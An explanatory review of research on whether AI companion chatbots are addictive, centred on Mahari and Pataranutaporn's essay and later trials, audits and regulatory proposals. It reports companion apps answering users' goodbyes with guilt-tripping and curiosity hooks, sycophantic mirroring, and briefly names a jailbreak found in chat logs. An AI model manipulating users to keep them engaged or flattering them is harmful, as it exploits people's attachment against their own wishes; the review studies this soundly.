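# Addictive intelligence: Mahari and Pataranutaporn on dependence on AI companions

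## The argument that AI companions could be addictive

AI companions are chatbots that people use for an ongoing personal relationship, such as a friendship or a romance. De Freitas (2026) writes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that, unlike ordinary assistants, they answer with empathy and have no particular task to finish, and their makers build them to support long-term bonds. The review reports that XiaoIce has over 660 million users, Character.AI has 28 million active users and Replika has 2.5 million. Some people also use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as companions.

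Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn, both then at the MIT Media Lab, warned in August 2024 that AI companions could become addictive. Mahari was finishing a joint law degree and doctorate at Harvard and MIT, focusing on computational law, the use of algorithms in the study and practice of law. Pataranutaporn studies how people interact with AI and now co-directs an MIT lab with Pattie Maes, according to the Center for Humane Technology. The idea came out of a conversation between the two friends. In *Regulating Addictive AI with Robert Mahari*, a March 2025 episode of the podcast Pondering AI, Mahari recalled that hardly anyone seemed to be discussing what AI might do to human relationships.

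In *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, Mahari and Pataranutaporn (2024) argue that public worry about AI focuses on systems that escape control and overlooks systems that charm their users. They say generative AI can produce endless content for one person's taste, reflects back what that person wants, and gives affection without asking for any. They expect companies that earn money from engagement to strengthen these qualities through manipulative design, and warn that people who grow used to such a partner may lose the ability to live with real ones. They offer evidence for only some of these claims and call for research on the rest.

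### Endless content for one person

The argument starts with the supply of content. A generative model writes on the fly and never runs out, while TikTok and its rivals, however absorbing, depend on what people film and upload. Mahari and Pataranutaporn concede that earlier generations raised the alarm about addiction to novels, television and smartphones, but they answer that human capacity limited all of those media.

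The quantity of content is the weaker part of this contrast. TikTok already holds more video than anyone could watch, so a shortage of content can hardly be why people put the phone down. A chatbot adds replies written for one reader, in response to what that reader has just written. Mahari emphasized this when he spoke to Pondering AI, describing the concern as content that is "hyperpersonalized" and arrives in real time. The claim about supply therefore depends on how well the system adapts to its user.

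### A chatbot that becomes what its user expects

Mahari and Pataranutaporn call this fit "sycophancy." Researchers usually use the word for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users, which develops when it is trained on the answers people prefer. Mahari and Pataranutaporn use it more broadly, to mean that AI has no personality of its own and reflects whatever its users believe it to be.

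They base this on an experiment Pataranutaporn helped run, published as Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. The researchers asked 310 people to talk with a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and then rate it. They told a randomly chosen third that the chatbot cared about its users, another third that it had no motives, and the rest that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to GPT-3, an early large language model, and half to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, so the groups differed only in what they had been told.

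Most people believed what they were told about the chatbot, unless they were told it was malicious. MIT News, in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, reports that 88% of the first group thought the chatbot empathetic and 79% of the second thought it neutral, while only 44% of the third thought it malicious. Those who expected a caring chatbot also rated its advice more highly. People who believed the chatbot was caring wrote more warmly, its replies grew warmer in turn, and the difference in tone between the groups grew during the session. In the suspicious group, the tone became more negative in the same way. Scientific American adds that the rule-based chatbot showed no such effect, which makes sense if the effect depends on a model that takes its tone from the user's words.

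This is decent evidence for mirroring but weak evidence for addiction. Each person had only one session, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues call for research on long-term effects. The reported results concern trust and tone, not whether anyone wanted to come back. The essay also says that people who desire a caring AI will draw that behavior out of it, but the experimenters planted a belief, which is different from a desire. The loop also ran in both directions. A wary user gets colder responses and presumably finds the AI easier to leave, so the "echo chamber of affection" that the essay describes needs a user who already expects affection.

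### Affection without demands

Human relationships involve giving as well as taking. In their essay, Mahari and Pataranutaporn ask why anyone would bother to give "when we can simply take". Mahari said on the podcast that someone with an AI companion never has to sacrifice anything or wonder whether they have been a good friend. Pataranutaporn has since argued to KQED that chatbots that never push back are dangerous. Mahari conceded that this compliance is a design choice, since a company could build a companion that disagrees.

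Real companion apps fit the description less well than the essay suggests. De Freitas points out that many of them present themselves as having needs and vulnerabilities, and that users feel moved to look after them. The review draws on attachment theory, the branch of psychology that explains why people seek comfort from particular others, and on the urge to comfort someone in distress. An app that triggers both is harder to leave, because the user would lose a source of comfort and also abandon someone who seems to need them. De Freitas presents this as an account whose predictions still need testing. If it is right, users stay partly because companions request their attention, which the company sells or turns into subscriptions.

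### What companion apps say when users leave

Mahari and Pataranutaporn think companies will make matters worse. They write that internet platforms are addictive by design, and they blame dark patterns, which are design choices that steer users toward what serves the company, such as staying longer than they meant to. They expect the same incentives to produce companions that offer "hedonism as a service".

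In August 2024 this was a forecast. Two months later, in the podcast interview *Robert Mahari on Addictive Intelligence, Digital Attachment Disorders, and Other AI-related Concerns* (Frazier, Mahari and Patja 2024), Mahari said it was still unclear whether AI systems contained dark patterns at all. He expected the pressure to fall more on the makers of consumer apps than on the laboratories that train the models, and thought much would depend on how an app makes money. A company that sells monthly subscriptions wants customers to renew but to use the product as little as possible in between, whereas a company that sells advertising earns more from every extra hour of use.

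The best test so far is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which examines how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. The researchers first checked that people do say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of chat logs, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and among the most engaged users the share was over half. The researchers then audited six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user, exchange four rounds of messages with a companion and announce that it was leaving. They did this 200 times per app, and two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

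| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried advertising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

Across the first five apps, the total was 374 of 1,000 replies, or 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, so a companion app can evidently let people leave. Chai carried advertising but had the lowest rate of the five, which is not what Mahari's reasoning would suggest, though six apps are too few to settle the matter.

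The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics were to imply that the user was hurting the companion, or to hint at something the user would miss by leaving, as in "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing."

To measure the effect of such lines, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and people were free to leave or keep chatting. After the plain farewell, they stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. After the "one more thing" line, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The other four tactics drew averages of between 0.9 and 1.6 messages. The paper reports a boost of up to 14 times. Curiosity explained why people stayed after the "one more thing" line, and anger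 accounted for some of the extra messages across all the tactics, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In the 250 prolonged conversations that the researchers read, three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to go.

The multiple is large, but the delay is under a minute and a half. An experiment of this kind can show that a line delays someone's departure, but not that the person returns the next day or uses the app compulsively. A follow-up with 1,160 people also found that the curiosity line worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so its effect seems to come more from curiosity than from emotional attachment.

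De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people the same replies from a fictional company. Clinging and coercive replies made people more willing to drop the app and speak badly of it, while the curiosity line did not make them more willing to do either than a neutral goodbye did. The tactic that kept people longest was therefore among those they resented least, so competition between apps is unlikely to eliminate it.

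The essay describes dark patterns as deliberate, but the audit does not establish whether these replies came from developers' instructions or emerged from the models' training. Some may simply continue a role-play, such as those in which the character grabs the user's arm.

### Digital attachment disorder, and what "addictive" means

The last and boldest claim in the argument is that repeated contact with sycophantic companions "may ultimately atrophy" the part of people that can engage with others who have desires of their own. Mahari and Pataranutaporn propose calling the result "digital attachment disorder", a term they coined and not a recognized diagnosis. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Mahari described the mechanism as unlearning, in which people who receive only praise get out of the habit of reciprocity. The only evidence he could point to was children who seem to have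 trouble telling voice assistants from people, and he added that he and Pataranutaporn had not done the research. He also said that the whole concern might be exaggerated, and that he hoped it was.

One can just as easily argue the opposite, that rehearsing with a chatbot might help a shy person do better with people. De Freitas cites a survey in which 18% of American teenagers used companions to practice social interaction. In the same review, published two years after the essay, he still calls for rigorous study of whether companions replace human company.

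The essay never defines "addictive". Mahari tried to on Pondering AI, after warning that addiction was not his field and that its definition is "highly debated". The usual definitions, he said, involve a recurring behavior with negative consequences, and both have to be present. He thought the recurring behavior easy to foresee and the harms harder to pin down, and he named three:

- Lost time. People often report spending longer on these platforms than they would like.
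- Weaker relational skills, through the unlearning described above.
- Loss of dignity. Mahari imagined people who live out their days inside realities that AI has made for them, which he called "a very sad existence" for most, though perhaps a net benefit for those with nowhere else to turn.

These are very different kinds of harm. Researchers can ask people whether they regret the hours, and they can track social skills over time. But they can't use a questionnaire to settle whether a contented user is living without dignity, because that is a moral judgment, which the user may reject.

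The two-part test is also too broad. Someone who runs every day on a bad knee meets both conditions, but few would call that an addiction. The test doesn't require compulsion, the sense of being unable to stop. Of Mahari's three harms, only the complaint about unwanted hours of use comes close to describing compulsion.

Frequency of use alone doesn't show who is addicted either. *Supportive? Addictive? Abusive? How AI companions affect our mental health*, an article on the MIT Media Lab's site, reports a survey in which 42% of companion users logged on a few times a week, 15% logged on every day, and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour. If companions are addictive in a strong sense, the addicted are probably a minority of heavy users. Even heavy use may reflect attachment rather than addiction. De Freitas lists a wish to stay close and distress at separation among the signs of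 attachment. These resemble craving and withdrawal, but people also feel them about their spouses. Only harm distinguishes addiction from attachment, so the case for calling companions addictive depends on evidence of harm.

### Is sexual role-play the second most popular use of AI?

To show that AI companionship had already arrived, Mahari and Pataranutaporn cite their "analysis of a million ChatGPT interaction logs", in which sexual role-play was the second most common use of AI. This is the essay's most striking finding, but it does not hold up well.

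Mahari told Frazier that it came from an unrelated study of training data. That study, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), audited the websites whose text goes into language models. The team wanted to compare what those websites offer with what people ask of chatbots, and took the chatbot requests from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. They sorted 100 conversations by hand to develop categories, then had GPT-4o label 1,000 more, chosen at random. Creative writing accounted for over 30% and sexual content for 12%.

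The 12% figure comes from a sample of 1,000 conversations, so it has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Labeling is the bigger problem. Longpre and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-4o's labels and found that 18% were wrong. The category included sexual fiction as well as role-play, so a request for an erotic short story counted even if the user had no interest in the chatbot as a partner. One line of the instructions to GPT-4o described the category even more broadly, as "inappropriate or illicit content requests", which could include requests that were illegal but not sexual.

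The users may also not have been typical. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations for *WildChat* between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no account needed, through Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models. The chats came from 204,736 internet addresses, about 22% of them in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), users had to agree twice to the collection and release of their conversations, which may have put some people off. But people might also use a free, anonymous service for requests they would rather not make from a personal account. Longpre and colleagues themselves warned that visitors to such a technical site might be more likely to test ChatGPT for inappropriate uses.

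A few enthusiasts also account for a disproportionate number of conversations in the logs, so a topic's share of conversations can be much larger than its share of users. Zhao and colleagues found that 211 users had entered one jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions, 3,903 times, or about 18 times each. It was called "Narotica". WildChat's mix of tasks is also unusual. *Clio* (2024), an analysis of how people use the chatbot Claude, found a significantly different mix in WildChat, where a large percentage of conversations were requests for image-generator prompts.

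The data show that roughly an eighth of the sampled conversations, on one anonymous service in 2023 and 2024, involved sexual requests. Mahari was more careful in the interview than in the essay. He said that people who consent to such studies may differ from the average user, and that some users in the logs were only trying to get ChatGPT to say something dirty.

Other data suggest that sex is less central and companionship more so. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) asked 404 users of companion chatbots what they talked about. Casual conversation was the most common answer (26%), followed by entertainment (22%) and mental health (14%). Romantic or sexual exchange was rare, though people may underreport it. In more recent ChatGPT conversations, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants treated the system as a companion in 14.2% of turns, as an advisor in 47.6% and as an assistant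 in 38.1%. The companion role was always the smallest, but it grew over time. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that 46.8% of chatbot users who did not give companionship as their main purpose still described the relationship in terms of companionship. That is better support than the log figure for the essay's underlying point that people were already letting AI into their lives as friends and confidants.

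## What studies have found about dependence and loneliness

Finding out whether AI companions harm people requires studies that follow the same users over time. Researchers have asked whether companions relieve loneliness, create dependence, or cause social displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people. Talking with a companion relieves loneliness for a while. The evidence for dependence and displacement is weaker, mainly because participants chose how much time to spend with a chatbot.

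### Relief from loneliness

De Freitas summarizes experiments from his own group in which people felt less lonely right after talking to an AI companion. Talking to the companion helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-focused assistant. The relief came mostly from feeling heard. People who used the companion daily for a week kept getting the benefit, but it did not build up from one session to the next.

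Comparison with a stranger is a fairly weak test of an AI companion. De Freitas also cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. That comparison may have favored the humans, because the peers had met briefly face to face and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

Results over several weeks depend on what researchers compare the companion with. In a six-week trial that De Freitas cites, college students with a wellness companion felt less lonely and more connected to their university than students who got no app. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) used a stricter comparison, randomly assigning 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among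 the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which the researchers measured with questions about friendships, family and belonging.

The Replika group reported a stronger desire to connect after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, but not at the end of the study. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. But they asked participants only whether they wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment, so the answers don't show that anyone sought these out.

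The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Its participants had also agreed to do whatever task they were given, and lonely people who seek out an AI companion may respond differently.

### Dependence in the MIT and OpenAI trial

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, including Pataranutaporn, ran a much larger trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

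The researchers measured emotional dependence, in which people feel they need the chatbot and are distressed when separated from it. One item read, "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot." They also measured problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences, such as lost sleep or failed attempts to cut down.

In a four-week study by Fang and colleagues, most participants showed very little dependence or loneliness. The average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week, and it did not rise over the next three weeks. Loneliness fell slightly during the month, and so did socializing with people. Because every participant used a chatbot, the study can't show whether the chatbot caused these changes. The researchers point out that holidays or the time of year could explain them.

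People who spent more time with the chatbot scored worse on all four measures at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' earlier scores.

| Outcome | Scale | Difference per standard deviation of daily use | Predicted difference for ten more minutes a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.034 | about +0.13 |
| Socializing with people | 0 to 5 | −0.054 | about −0.20 |
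| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | +0.106 | about +0.39 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.040 | about +0.15 |

The researchers converted daily time into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's times were spread, although the paper labels daily use in minutes in some places. The coefficient of 0.106 is therefore the difference in dependence associated with one standard deviation of daily use, not one minute. They do not report how many minutes one standard deviation was, but the confidence intervals around their group comparisons imply about 2.7, assuming they calculated these on 981 people. Ten minutes is then about 3.7 standard deviations, which corresponds to 0.39 points of dependence (3.7 × 0.106). Reading the coefficient as per minute would give more than a full point.

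Ten more minutes of use a day predicts a dependence score about 0.4 points higher. That is a noticeable difference when the average is 1.45, but the estimate extrapolates beyond most of the data. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, so ten more would nearly triple their use, and few talked to the chatbot for that long.

The association may be weaker than this. A second analysis in the paper, which uses each person's weekly scores, gives a coefficient of 0.03, or about 0.1 points for ten minutes. This is lower partly because the weekly scores include the first week's, which also served as the starting point. The regression behind the table lists 981 people but 4,896 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it counted each person five times and so made the results look more certain than they are.

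Because people chose how long to talk, the association between long sessions and dependence does not show that the sessions caused it. Someone who was growing lonelier or more attached during the month may have talked more as a result.

The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot version and the kind of conversation, and those comparisons give little support to the essay's claim that an affectionate AI makes people dependent. People given a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, ended up 0.06 points less dependent than people who could talk about anything. People used the engaging voice, which was told to express feelings and reflect the user's emotions, for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Yet they ended up 0.11 points less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time.

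Both differences are tiny, and neither is statistically significant in the analysis of weekly scores. If an engaging voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them dependent, the comparison would also leave out that harm because it holds time constant.

### Habit, attachment and grief

Guingrich and Graziano tested habit more directly by asking 65 people from each group, four weeks after their trial ended, whether they had continued using Replika or playing word games. Fourteen of the Replika users (22%) had continued after the trial, compared with 40 of the word-game players (62%). At the four-week mark, six people were still using Replika and 26 were still playing the games. The result suggests that Replika is not habit-forming for the average adult who tries it for three weeks, but a sample of 65 is too small to show much about a vulnerable minority.

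They also describe a five-week experiment in which 89 people discussed personal matters with a chatbot for about ten minutes a day. The participants grew more attached to the chatbot but no more dependent on it.

Regular users of companion apps often stop using them. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108, about a quarter, had quit. The heaviest users at the start were the most likely to continue, but people who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than anyone else.

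Some users, though, become deeply attached to their companions. De Freitas describes a study of how people reacted when companies changed a chatbot they had grown close to. After Replika removed erotic role-play, users sounded sadder in their Reddit posts, showed more signs of poor mental health and described the companion as lost. OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 also provoked a backlash, but users showed weaker signs of loss. In a survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology listed, and to mourn only a pet more. They also felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships.

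Half of the dependence questionnaire measures distress at separation, which is also a normal part of attachment. The users who post after an update are probably the most upset. The survey asked users to predict their grief, and people may be bad at predicting it.

### People who call themselves addicted

Some users have no doubt that they are addicted. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use. Users reported symptoms that addiction researchers would recognize, including conflict with the rest of their lives and relapse after trying to stop. The researchers sorted the accounts into three types:

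- Escapist Roleplay, in which people lose themselves in invented stories.
- Pseudosocial Companion, in which the chatbot serves as a friend or partner.
- Epistemic Rabbit Hole, in which people keep pursuing information.

The "AI Genie" of the title is the idea that users can get exactly what they want with minimal effort. Mahari and Pataranutaporn had a similar fear about content made for one person. Their other concern, affection without demands, applies most clearly to the companion type. It's unclear from the accounts how common any of this is, because the researchers found them by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked". The researchers describe cases as relatively rare.

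Romance may not be the riskiest use of AI companions. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities for the role the AI played and signs of addiction in the user. Posts about AI romantic partners often described using the AI to change one's mood (38%). Disruption to daily life was more common in posts about AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%) than in those about romantic partners. Disruption is better evidence of harm, since people also use music and friends to change their mood.

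Agarwal and colleagues identified signs of addiction by interpreting posts, without examining the users. They also relabeled tolerance, a standard sign of addiction, as "attachment to chatbot". Tolerance means needing more and more of something to get the same effect, but a person can be attached to a companion without developing tolerance.

### Whether the questionnaires capture dependence

The low scores in the trials are less reassuring if the questionnaires miss what people mean by dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. They asked participants whether they felt dependent on AI and gave them items from several questionnaires, including the two that Fang and colleagues used.

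Seventy-four people said they were dependent, but on average they disagreed with the questionnaire items. Their median answer to the item about being emotionally dependent was 1, the lowest possible and the same as everyone else's. In their own words, they described dependence as turning to AI constantly, saving effort, and handing over their learning, decisions and emotional work. Some felt that their own abilities were fading. They used chatbots more often than the others, but their sessions were not significantly longer, so a safeguard based on session length might miss them.

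Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so most of them probably had a practical kind of dependence in mind. A questionnaire about unbearable emptiness may suit someone in love with a Replika character but miss a student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT. Answers to several items did rise with self-described dependence, so the questionnaires can still show that one group is more dependent than another. But a low average score doesn't show that hardly anyone is dependent.

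Low scores also make it harder to study who develops problematic use. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed up with 114 people from the five-week experiment a year after it ended. Those who had talked to a chatbot about personal matters each day did not differ significantly from the comparison group. Across both groups, the average score for problematic use was 1.62 out of 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint.

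All four motives the researchers asked about (escape, social contact, entertainment and practical help) predicted more problematic use a year later, with no significant difference between them. People who had reported any social motive scored about half a point higher than those with none, and the gap was similar for escape. Using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties explained more of the link between motives and problematic use than how often people used it. This held even for people with practical motives, which suggests that a person can start using AI for work tasks and gradually come to rely on it emotionally.

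One reason for caution is that Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end, so some people may already have had the problem when they reported their motives. The questionnaire also counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a symptom, so it partly measures the same emotional use that is meant to predict the problem. And the researchers left out the items on feeling anxious without access to AI and failing to cut down, which come closest to compulsion, because another questionnaire in their survey covered similar topics.

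### Less time with other people

If AI companions displace human relationships, heavy users should see less of their friends and family. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT more scored lower on socializing. But the questionnaire counts how many relatives and friends a person has heard from, feels close to or can confide in. It doesn't measure hours spent with them, so it can't show whether ChatGPT use replaced that time. Guingrich and Graziano found that Replika had no significant effect on relationships with family and friends, but their participants had to use it for only ten minutes a day, which leaves plenty of time for other people.

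The year-long Character.AI study tested more directly whether chatbots displace human contact. Zhang and colleagues measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. People who scored higher on any of these at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. They multiplied the two associations to estimate how much of the link between chatbot use and well-being is explained by time spent with others.

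Intensity of use has an association of −0.17 with contact, and contact has an association of about 0.14 with well-being. Multiplying these gives about −0.02, a very small effect: someone whose use was one standard deviation higher would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by way of reduced contact. The estimates don't support the researchers' conclusion that lower contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and well-being. The part of the association that does not run through contact is −0.05 or −0.06, more than twice as large, although it is not statistically significant.

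Only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey, largely because many had left the recruitment website. Heavy users and happier people were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure, but they can't know how those who didn't return fared.

A more basic difficulty is the order of events. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, and time with people, covered by a single question, had not been measured before. Character.AI may have drawn users away from their friends, but it is just as possible that people who had moved to a new city, lost a partner or become depressed saw fewer people and turned to Character.AI to make up for it. The order is clear for chatbot use at the start of the study and well-being a year later, but the two had no significant direct link. There was an indirect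 link, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users and heavy use at follow-up went with lower well-being, but it was only −0.02 to −0.03 and relies on the same follow-up survey.

Loneliness could lead people to use AI companions, and using them could then lead people to make less effort to see anyone. A trial could separate these effects by asking a random half of heavy users to cut down for a few months, then checking whether they spent the freed time with other people and felt better.

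## Regulation by design and the authors' other proposals

Even if AI companions harm some users, governments shouldn't necessarily restrict them. Mahari and Pataranutaporn think ordinary regulation is poorly suited to these products. Most of their proposals would instead change the technology or the incentives of the companies that sell it.

### Love, liberty and consent

Mahari and Pataranutaporn compare interfering in AI relationships to outlawing adultery, which they call illiberal meddling in personal affairs. They accept that some limits are clear even in a free society, such as the ban on child sexual abuse material, but most use of companions is far from any such limit. They draw on the work of Sherry Turkle, an MIT psychologist who studies people's relationships with technology, to ask the harder question of who may tell someone that "what you like is not what you deserve."

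Mahari added on Pondering AI that the usual grounds for regulating a bad habit are missing. Smokers harm the people around them and leave society with medical bills, while someone who spends every day with an AI companion may hurt nobody else. This seems to concede too much, because if companions weaken people's ability to relate to others, as he and Pataranutaporn fear, then partners, children and friends are also harmed. Still, the law rarely intervenes when people are inattentive to their friends.

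Mahari and Pataranutaporn doubt that adults' consent to using AI companions means much, because the system has learned from a vast amount of human culture and can adapt to patterns in the user's behavior. They add that for many users the alternative is no relationship at all. Mahari pointed out that European data protection law relies heavily on consent, so regulators would need other tools if consent stopped being meaningful. But unequal knowledge doesn't void consent by itself. Patients know far less than their doctors, and the law addresses this by placing duties on doctors.

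Some legal scholars see less conflict between liberty and regulation. Lawrence (2023), in *Addiction and Liberty*, argues for a constitutional right to freedom from addiction, which legislators may protect by empowering people against companies that try to addict them without their consent. Steigman (2026), in *Addictive by Design?*, describes a proposal by Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to treat harmful companion algorithms as design defects under product liability law. Courts would then assess the product's design without restricting users' choices. Both approaches require evidence that a particular design is addictive or harmful.

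### Building the rule into the product

Regulation by design means building a legal or safety aim into a product so that the product itself enforces it. Mahari and Pataranutaporn give the example of toys made larger than an infant's mouth to prevent choking. Mahari's own example is a self-driving car that receives the current speed limit and cannot exceed it. For AI companions, the two authors want designs that make the product less desirable as a substitute for people but still useful for other purposes.

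Toys are easier to make safe by design than AI companions, because a designer can measure an infant's mouth, and a toy too big for one infant's mouth is too big for nearly all of them. Nobody knows the equivalent measurement for a companion, and it probably differs between users. Mahari admitted in March 2025 that the essay "didn't really offer concrete solutions", so its proposals are best read as starting points for finding them.

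### Changing the model itself

Two of Mahari and Pataranutaporn's proposals concern the model. The first is to extend alignment tuning, which trains models to behave in line with human preferences, to cover their addictive potential. The second is to use mechanistic interpretability, which attempts to reverse-engineer how a model makes decisions. They hope it could identify the parts of a model that cause harmful behavior, so that developers can remove them.

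The closest trial of these ideas is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model. A steering vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, here seeking a relationship with the user through humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest. Adding the vector makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model more formal. A multiplier sets the strength, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), and at 0 the model behaves as usual. In a check with 297 people, the trait rose steadily with the multiplier and the replies stayed coherent.

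The researchers then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths. The participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats. The table compares the models that sought a relationship with those that avoided one.

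| Outcome, on a 100-point scale | Difference with relationship-seeking models |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Over the month, people's preference for the relationship-seeking models shrank while their attachment to them grew. In the first session, people found these models 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew, and faster with the relationship-seeking models. Most of that rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. After four weeks, the two groups did not differ in emotional or social health.

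Kirk and colleagues' study is better evidence than the MIT and OpenAI trial that warmth itself causes attachment, because the researchers varied the warmth directly and found an effect. It does not show that warmth causes addiction. They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that these participants grew sadder at parting while liking the AI less. They estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would fit this pattern. But the pattern depends partly on the trend in four weekly ratings of sadness, and participants could fit it without showing compulsive use or any harm.

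The results suggest that developers collect preferences for alignment tuning too early. They usually do so after single conversations, when a relationship-seeking model has its biggest advantage. In the fourth week, users would still rate such a model higher, but by a smaller margin. A developer who wanted users to become less attached would therefore have to train for that directly and accept a slightly less engaging product.

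On interpretability, the trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that developers can turn a known trait up or down. The researchers chose the trait in advance and built the vector from examples of it. Finding an unknown cause of harm inside a model would be much harder.

Turning the trait down doesn't always reduce attachment, either. Attachment peaked at a strength of 0.5 and was lower at full strength, perhaps because people found so much warmth off-putting. A regulator who ordered a company to halve the warmth of a companion at full strength could therefore make people more attached to it. The median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, below the peak, so turning it down should reduce attachment. But among the people who chose to say goodbye to their AI at the end of the study, 15.8% of those with the coldest model felt worse afterward, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

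Two other safeguards look less promising on this evidence. Limiting a companion's memory would have changed little, because access to earlier chats mostly had no effect. A rule about tone would not affect what people talk about, which mattered more for reliance than tone did. Personal conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with political ones.

### Testing companions on people

Developers usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. Mahari and Pataranutaporn want tests that involve real users, including vulnerable ones, because they think addiction arises from the interaction between a system and a person. The British trial shows that such a test is feasible with the general public, but it took a month and about 2,000 people. Testing lonely or mentally ill people would also expose them to the suspected hazard, so researchers would have to watch them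 closely and be ready to stop the test.

Fixed benchmarks require far fewer resources. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) presents a benchmark for companionship behavior based on 53 detailed Reddit posts about emotional relationships with AI. The researchers identified 31 themes, such as grief, love or giving the AI a name, and used three language models to write messages on each, which produced 368 test prompts. They sent these to four models and used a fifth, Qwen-3, to check each reply for behavior that reinforces companionship, such as flattery or posing as human, and behavior that maintains boundaries, such as suggesting that the user talk to a friend.

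All four models reinforced companionship more often than they set boundaries, Google's Gemma-3 most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Replies rarely presented the AI as better than human company. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users spoke of love or friendship, but it and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries when users disclosed problems such as loneliness or grief. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken when users are most vulnerable. This conclusion fits Claude better than OpenAI's o3-mini, which set more boundaries with vulnerable users.

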